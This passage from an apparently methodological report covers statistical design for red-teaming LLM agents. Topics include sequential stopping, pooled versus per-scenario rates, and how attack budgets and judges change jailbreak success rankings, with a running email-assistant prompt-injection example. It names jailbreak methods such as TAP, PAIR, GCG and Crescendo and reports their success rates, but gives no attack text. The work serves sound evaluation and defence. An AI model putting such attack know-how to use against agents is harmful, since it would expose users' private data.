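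Pilditch, who works at AISI, tested the Bayesian approach in a program called optstop. The program repeatedly estimates a model's average score and stops the test when the 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than five percentage points wide. As a fallback, it also stops if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch ran about 2,000 trials in each of nine settings and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the settings with yes-or-no outcomes, which most resemble attack tests, it would have saved 59% to 84%. All nine settings used ordinary benchmarks such as maths problems and writing tasks, and the lowest success rate was about 5%.

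Other results in the same work are less encouraging for tests of rare attacks:

- In simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability of containing the true average did so only about 80% of the time.
- When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it.
- With a nominal rate of 1%, optstop without its safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the actual 0.65% in the simulated data.

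The safeguard multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated rate is very low, so the test continues. In the simulation with the low rate, it delayed the stop to 910 trials and brought the estimate down to 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to take effect when the estimate was below 10%. The program's default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it in normal use. The statistical model also keeps every item's success rate above about 0.25%, so it cannot support a claim that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts.

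Pilditch measured the 80% figure in simulations with a fixed number of trials. The figure therefore shows that a posterior can be overconfident even without early stopping, but it does not refute the Bayesian argument about stopping.

### Choosing what to test next

A tester can also save attempts by choosing the most informative test at each step. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of earlier models to predict which of 500 questions a new model would answer correctly. They compared several ways of choosing the next question and counted how many questions each needed to reach a given precision.

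No method was best in every case, and picking questions at random was often competitive. In one experiment, a method that chose questions for their expected evidence did much worse than random choice when combined with a betting-based confidence sequence, even though it used the true probabilities. When a question is very unlikely to be chosen, its result must carry a large weight, so the tester has to keep bets small to avoid risking a negative balance. Progress was also slower when the new model differed substantially from the earlier ones, because the predictions were less accurate.

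Agent testers should expect this second problem, because a new model or defence can change which attacks work. The experiments used simulated models. Hsu and Shekhar warn that their program checks only a grid of possible rates and is not in general a valid confidence sequence. In the first set of experiments, they checked its coverage in only 50 runs per setting, too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%.

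*CELEUS* (2026) reports a clearer gain from a method that starts with a fixed pool of test items and a prediction of each result that takes little compute, then gets the real result only where that seems most useful. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than other methods. Predictions from small models contributed 10% to 23% when a larger model was being tested.

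The method suits a tester who has 1,000 stored attack transcripts and can't afford to have people read them all. A cheap judge scores every transcript, and a person checks a selection. *CELEUS* corrects the judge's average by adding the error found in each checked transcript, divided by the probability of choosing that transcript and by the size of the pool. Suppose the judge missed a success in a transcript that had a 1 in 500 chance of being chosen. This one check adds 1/(1,000 × 0.002), or 0.5, to the average. Later checks average out such jumps, but the jumps grow as the probability shrinks, so the method needs a minimum probability for every transcript.

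Reading more transcripts from the pool cannot remove the uncertainty about attacks outside it. *CELEUS* allows 4.7 percentage points on either side for this uncertainty when the pool has 1,000 transcripts and the tester reserves half of the 5% chance of error for it. The method therefore reduces human judging, but a precise claim about future attacks still needs a larger pool.

### One answer for all scenarios or one for each

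Scenarios usually differ in difficulty, so a tester has to decide whether to estimate one average rate or a separate rate for each scenario. In a pooled design, the tester draws a scenario for each attempt with probability proportional to its importance and keeps one confidence sequence for the average. In a stratified design, the tester keeps a separate confidence sequence for each scenario, or stratum.

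Hait compared the designs on the stored answers of two older open models to questions in 57 subjects. The task was to establish which model was better on average under three weightings of the subjects. The best stratified designs needed medians of 23,985 to 30,385 comparisons, depending on the weighting. The pooled design needed 305 under each weighting.

The stratified design needs so many observations because it has to keep all 57 intervals valid at the same time. Each interval gets only a 57th of the permitted error, and the widths add up when the tester combines the intervals into an average. Hait calculates that, for equally important strata of similar difficulty, the number of observations rises at least in proportion to the number of strata. A campaign with 40 scenarios would therefore need at least 40 times as many attempts. Hait calls the method deliberately conservative and notes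 that sharper ones exist for testers who only want the average.

A success rate pooled across scenarios can hide a serious weakness. If attacks succeed 20% of the time in one scenario out of 40 and never in the others, the pooled rate is only 0.5%, even if the weak scenario involves deleting files. A tester could pool the ordinary scenarios and test separately each of the few that could lead to irreversible harm, dividing the permitted error among all the tests.

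Hait also tested a compromise for a tester who is unsure how to weight the scenarios. The tester must list the possible weightings beforehand, then uses a single stream of comparisons for all of them. With three weightings, this gave valid intervals for all three after a median of 445 comparisons. Showing only that the same model was better under all three took 285 comparisons, compared with about 200 for one weighting.

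A tester can also try some scenarios disproportionately often and correct for it afterwards by multiplying each result by the scenario's intended weight divided by its chance of being chosen. If a scenario makes up 10% of real use but 40% of the attempts, each success in it counts as a quarter of a success. The tester can change the probabilities during the campaign, as long as each choice depends only on past results and the tester logs the probability used. Every scenario that counts towards the average must keep some chance of being chosen.

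### Learning attackers, new versions and weak-looking scenarios

The bet against "attacks succeed at most 1% of the time" requires only that, if the claim is true, the next attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. The attacker can learn, the tester can switch scenarios, and the developer can change the agent during the campaign. If the money still reaches 20, the tester can conclude that the success rate exceeded 1% on at least one attempt.

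A conclusion that the agent is safe is much more fragile. Suppose an attacker spends its first 80 attempts learning how the email assistant responds and then succeeds 10% of the time. Wald's test with rates of 1% and 5% would have stopped after 72 failed attempts, with the conclusion that the assistant is safe. The tester could instead count each run of 200 attempts as one observation, like the simulated weeks in the previous section, and apply the same two rates to whole runs. Reaching the same conclusion would then take 72 runs without a success, or 14,400 attempts, and cost $2,880 instead of $14.40.

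Zhou and colleagues express the same asymmetry as two competing claims. The first is that the model performs well enough on every sufficiently common group of inputs. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which the model fails and keep finding such groups. Disproving the first claim shows that the model has a weakness, while disproving the second shows only that the model passed this particular audit.

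Zhou and colleagues prove that the two results become equivalent as the budget grows, provided the auditor's search is certain to eventually find a weakness if one exists. No one can guarantee that for an attacker who writes free text. The proof also covers only weaknesses that affect a minimum share of inputs, and a single rare text that reliably hijacks an agent may fall below any such minimum. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness after a weak audit. Their method can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations in some cases, but in attack testing it is mainly useful for showing that an agent is vulnerable.

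Changing the agent also undermines a safety claim, because clean results from the old version may not apply to the new one. If the tester starts again after every update and each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten unsafe versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. To keep the chance across all ten at 5%, the tester can require the money to reach 200 instead of 20 for each version. In a bet on a 1% rate against 5%, this raises the clean attempts needed from 73 to 129. Provider updates are harder to handle because the tester may not notice them. Both *CELEUS* and optstop assume that the model stays the same during the test.

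Scenarios that a tester picks because they looked weak will often look less weak when tested again. Suppose all 40 scenarios have a true success rate of 2%, and the tester makes 25 attempts at each. There is a 98% chance that at least one scenario will show two or more successes, an apparent rate of 8% or higher. If the tester picks that scenario and includes those 25 attempts in its final estimate, the estimate will be too high. An anytime-valid guarantee for one scenario does not correct for selecting the worst of 40.

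### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Testers can keep most of the freedom of an open-ended search by dividing the campaign into a search stage and a separate confirmation stage. Hait recommends a separate confirmation stage when someone has adjusted the outcomes, models or stopping rule after seeing data, and the same approach could work for an attack campaign.

In the exploration stage, the tester can change attackers, turn limits and scenarios at will and stop whenever the search seems unproductive. If a second check confirms a success, that proves the attack can work, and the developer can start on a fix immediately. But the tester doesn't use success rates from this stage as estimates.

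Before the confirmation stage, the tester writes down:

- the version of the agent, with its system prompt, tools and safeguards;
- the attacker, including any notes it may keep from exploration, and when its memory is reset;
- the scenarios and their weights or selection probabilities;
- the turn limit, the judge and what counts as one observation;
- the rates to tell apart, the permitted errors, the stopping rule and the maximum budget.

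The attacker should usually keep what it learned during exploration, since a real attacker can rehearse. The tester discards only the counts from exploration and makes all confirmation attempts in fresh sessions.

Suppose exploration of the email assistant took 50 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, cost $400, and found three scenarios that looked weak. In the confirmation stage, the tester attacks each of the three up to 300 more times with a set of prewritten messages, testing a 5% success rate against 1%. Because three scenarios are being tested, the likelihood ratio for each has to reach 60 instead of 20 to keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%. Four successes in the first 60 attempts would be enough. If a scenario's true rate is 5%, the test will detect it more than nine times in ten and take a little over 100 attempts on average. This stage costs at most $180.

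A scenario that reaches 300 attempts without a verdict remains undecided, because this test was designed only to confirm weaknesses. To claim that the assistant as a whole resists attack, the tester needs a second confirmation test with scenarios drawn at random from all 40, including those that looked strong. If the developer changes the assistant after either test, the tester can still use the exploration log to choose new attacks, but needs to run new confirmation attempts on the changed version.

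## Comparing and reporting results obtained with different budgets

Buyers and researchers often compare results from testers who chose different budgets. A larger budget raises the success rate, but it helps some attacks more than others, so rankings can change as well as percentages. Someone who looks only at the final figures may pick the wrong attack as the strongest or the wrong agent as the safest.

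### How the budget changes the order

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, ran its five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The first kept each attack's settings from its original publication, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model per request. The second allowed every attack at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after a failed conversation. Both budgets capped conversations at five turns, so they differed in how much the attacker could search.

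The table gives the results on GPT-5, with each attack's rank in brackets. Each attack's own judge scored the results in the first two columns, and the last column includes only successes that three judges agreed on.

| Attack | Original budget | Common limit | Common limit, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% (1) | 45.9% (2) | 11.3% (3) |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% (2) | 65.4% (1) | 7.6% (5) |
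| X-Teaming | 56.6% (3) | 31.8% (3) | 25.2% (1) |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% (4) | 15.1% (5) | 10.7% (4) |
| Crescendo | 24.1% (5) | 24.8% (4) | 18.3% (2) |

Each column has a different winner. The common limit cut X-Teaming from ten plans per request to one, and ActorBreaker from five to one. Crescendo never restarts, so the limit did not lower its success rate on GPT-5. On GPT-4o its success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, which is about eight more successful requests. A smaller budget should not help an attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance, and differences of five points elsewhere in the comparison may be too.

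The common limit may not have made the budgets equal either. Chain of Attack decides whether to move on partly by sending the target the same query without the earlier conversation, and Foot-in-the-Door tests its opening message on the target. *MT-JailBench* removed the Foot-in-the-Door check from a later experiment because it queried the target outside the count. These two attacks, which led under the common limit, may therefore have sent more than ten queries.

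The ranking of attacks that make independent attempts can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random spelling changes and with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack text. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with a single attempt, but the spelling changes were ahead at 15 attempts.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the budget grows simply because their successes are spread differently across scenarios. Suppose one attack always works in 30% of scenarios and never in the others, while a second works 5% of the time in every scenario. With one attempt per scenario, the first has a success rate of 30% and the second 5%. The second overtakes the first at seven attempts and reaches 54% at fifteen.

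*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, allowing each up to 100 queries per request. One was TAP, in which an attacking model develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for random spelling changes. Within 100 queries, the spelling changes succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP still led at 100 queries, by 85.0% to 54.5%, so a reversal on one model does not mean there will be one on another.

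### When success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and what resources they have. A comparison then has to meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the two probabilities would answer the question if the tester knew them exactly.
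- **Measurement validity:** the tests measure those probabilities accurately.

They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Adding patients would make both numbers more precise, but it would not make the comparison fairer.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another attack, GCG. For each request, the new attack took eight responses from each of 49 generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on 392 of the attack texts it produces on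 the way to its final one.

Simple repetition can also explain much of an attack's apparent advantage. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. On Llama 2 7B, the best succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 31% for asking once in plain words. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the plain requests 50 times each and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge and a very high temperature, so the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable.

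Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. The same model complied with none of 50 plain requests when each was sent once, but with half of them when each was sent 100 times, according to the judge that also checked how specific and convincing each answer was. A rough check by hand put the second figure at 42%. An attack that uses 100 attempts should therefore be judged against 100 tries of the plain request rather than one.

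A difference in judging can break the second condition even when the budgets are equal. Let r be the true success rate, h the share of real successes the judge recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is:

h × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose attacks succeed against each of two agents 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each agent's responses correctly. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks on the first agent as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If those shares are 90% and 30% for the second agent, the measured rate is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference in its errors, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each agent and attack.

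Identical test conditions are therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a fair comparison. Suppose a buyer is comparing two email assistants and wants to know the risk from one stranger over a week. If the first assistant's email provider delivers up to 20 messages a day from a stranger and the second's delivers up to five, the buyer should test the first assistant with 140 attempts and the second with 35, because those are the most messages a stranger could get delivered to each in a week.

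### What a common budget favours

Giving every attack the same budget still means choosing a size and a unit, and both choices favour some attacks over others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilds published attacks so that others can run them, keeps each attack's original settings because a single budget could make an attack run under conditions its designers didn't intend.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) allowed every attack at most ten steps, although GCG normally runs for 500. GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the small model Qwen3-4B under this limit, but that is little evidence of how it would perform with 500 steps.

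Researchers can also design an attack to suit the budget. After comparing the 11 attacks, He and colleagues combined some of the most efficient techniques into a new one. With 20 queries per request, it succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5, while the best of the four earlier attacks in that test reached 50%. The new attack is better for someone with 20 queries, but the result does not show that it would still lead with 2,000.

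This objection is a good reason to report several budgets, but it doesn't justify comparing attacks only at their original settings, which favors the attack with the most generous settings. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using the budget of the attacker described in the claim, such as the stranger with 140 emails. That stranger couldn't carry out an attack that needs 10,000 queries without practicing on a copy of the agent.

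To compare agents, a tester can use whichever attack works best against each agent within the budget, and doesn't need to compare the attacks fairly with each other. The tester chooses each attack on scenarios separate from those used for the final measurement, so that luck doesn't inflate the result.

### Attempts, cost or the whole curve

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the email assistant in 50 scenarios. One uses prewritten emails and costs 20 cents an attempt, while the other uses an adaptive attacking model and costs $1 an attempt. The table shows the share of scenarios each attack broke and the cost per scenario if the tester uses every attempt.

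| Attempts per scenario | Prewritten emails | Cost | Adaptive attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | $2 | 20% | $10 |
| 25 | 22% | $5 | 30% | $25 |
| 50 | 30% | $10 | 42% | $50 |
| 100 | 36% | $20 | 50% | $100 |
| 500 | 46% | $100 | not run | |

With **equal attempts**, the adaptive attacker looks better in every row. This is the right comparison if the attacker is limited mainly by access to the target, for example because the provider limits messages or bans accounts. He and colleagues measured budgets in queries to the target partly for this reason and partly because a tester can count queries for any model. But this count leaves out the attacking model's computation and the hours a person spends writing templates.

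At **equal cost**, the order reverses at $10, where the prewritten emails lead by 30% to 20%. At $100 the adaptive attacker is ahead again, by 50% to 46%. This comparison is appropriate when the attacker has plenty of access but little money.

**The cost of reaching a chosen success rate** is a single number for each attack, but it depends on the rate chosen. Breaking 30% of scenarios costs $10 with the prewritten emails and $25 with the adaptive attacker. Only the adaptive attacker reaches 50%, so the cost for the prewritten emails is unknown. Ehghaghi and colleagues record such a cost as infinite, which a reader could mistake for proof that the attack can never reach the chosen rate.

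They measure compute in arithmetic operations and find the same kind of disagreement in real data. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 98% of requests within ten queries, while fixed templates succeeded on 86%. But PAIR needed an average of 31.3 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, and the templates needed 21.2 trillion.

Very different attacks can be compared by the number of computing operations they use, but outsiders can't count these for a closed model. The total also includes operations used by the tester's judge, which a real attacker may not need. And a larger model uses more operations for every response, so it can look harder to break than a smaller model that is broken after the same number of queries.

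The choice of unit can also change which attacks appear efficient. In tests by He and colleagues, an attack called ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 queries to the target, but it called the attacking model many more times. *Jailbreak Foundry* counts tokens and lists ReNeLLM among the more efficient attacks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for such tests, records queries, elapsed time and operations separately, because a combined figure would not show which attacks are efficient for which attacker.

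Reporting the whole curve of success against budget seems best for most reports. If the report also gives the cost per attempt, readers can use the curve to make the other three comparisons. A tester who has kept the log can plot the curve without extra attempts, unless the attacker plans around the budget. In that case, the tester has to do separate runs for each budget.

### What to report

A report on an adversarial test should include at least the following:

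- The number of scenarios and of attempts per scenario. Without both, a reader can't tell a rate per attempt from a share of scenarios broken.
- The turn limit, and whether the attacker knew it. An attack that needs six turns never succeeds within five, and an attacker who knows the limit can plan for it.
- Restarts and parallel searches. On Vicuna, a small older model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites requests beat a fixed template by 64% to 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one and gave the template five responses instead of one, and the template won by 66% to 16%. Because they changed the searches and the number of responses together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.
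- What the attacker remembered between attempts and between scenarios, and how much it practised beforehand. Memory makes attempts dependent, which rules out several of the usual formulas. Practice queries also belong in the budget if they went to the real target.
- All the versions of the attack that the tester tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack missed requests that other versions broke, so a developer who fixes only what the best version found leaves known weaknesses open.
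- The judge, its instructions and its error rates for each agent and attack. The report should also say whether the same judge guided the attack, because a search can settle on responses that this particular judge wrongly accepts.
- Every rule for stopping an attempt, a run or the campaign. A run that the tester abandoned after 20 refusals is weaker evidence of security than one that failed 200 times.
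- The planned budget and the budget actually used. Crashes, account bans and refusals by the attacking model can turn 200 planned attempts into 140 real ones, and the result then supports a claim about 140.
- Whether success was still rising at the end. The tester can give the number of scenarios first broken in the second half of the budget. If the count went from eight at 100 attempts to 12 at 200, the figure at 200 is not a ceiling.

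### Reading a report of "0.5% attack success"

Suppose a vendor reports that 2,000 simulated attacks on the email assistant had "0.5% attack success". An operator wants to let strangers send up to 140 emails a week, with less than a 5% chance that any one of them extracts the private message within that week. As Kaur points out, a figure like the vendor's depends on the attack, the scoring, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. The operator therefore has to ask:

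1. **What does the 0.5% count?** Say the vendor made 50 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, never stopped early, and counted ten successes. If all ten came in one scenario, the attacker broke 2.5% of scenarios, and attacks on that one work 20% of the time. If they came in ten different scenarios, the attacker broke 25%.
2. **Which scenarios did the attacker break?** Ten unwanted calendar entries matter less than one leaked message.
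3. **Who was the attacker?** Prewritten emails may miss what an adaptive attacker would find. If the assistant replies to strangers, single emails also miss attacks that need a conversation.
4. **How good was the judge?** If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless responses and caught 90% of real successes, the true rate is about 0.1%. If it had no false alarms but missed half the successes, the true rate is 1%. Someone can check the ten flagged responses in an hour, but finding missed successes means reading a sample of the other 1,990.
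5. **When did the successes come?** If most came after attempt 40, a stranger with 140 emails would probably break more scenarios than the test did.
6. **Is this the product on sale?** A different model version, tool, filter or memory setting can change the rate.
7. **How many tests came before this one?** If the vendor tested ten versions and published the best result, luck probably accounts for part of it.
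8. **How many attacks will the assistant face?** A planted text that works on 0.5% of reads would succeed about 500 times if 100,000 assistants read it.

Even good answers would not be enough for this operator. Supporting the claim would take 8,177 attempts at the private message without a success, and the vendor made only 50. If one of them succeeded, the best estimate of the success rate is 2% per email, which gives a 94% chance of a leak within the week. If none did, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%, far above the 0.037% the claim allows.

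The report could support a more limited deployment, in which the assistant drafts emails but a person approves each one before it goes out. At 0.5% per attempt, a stranger who sends 140 emails a week would get at least one harmful draft in about half of all weeks. An operator might accept that rate if the vendor's attacker was at least as capable as the strangers the operator expects, and if the people approving the drafts read them.
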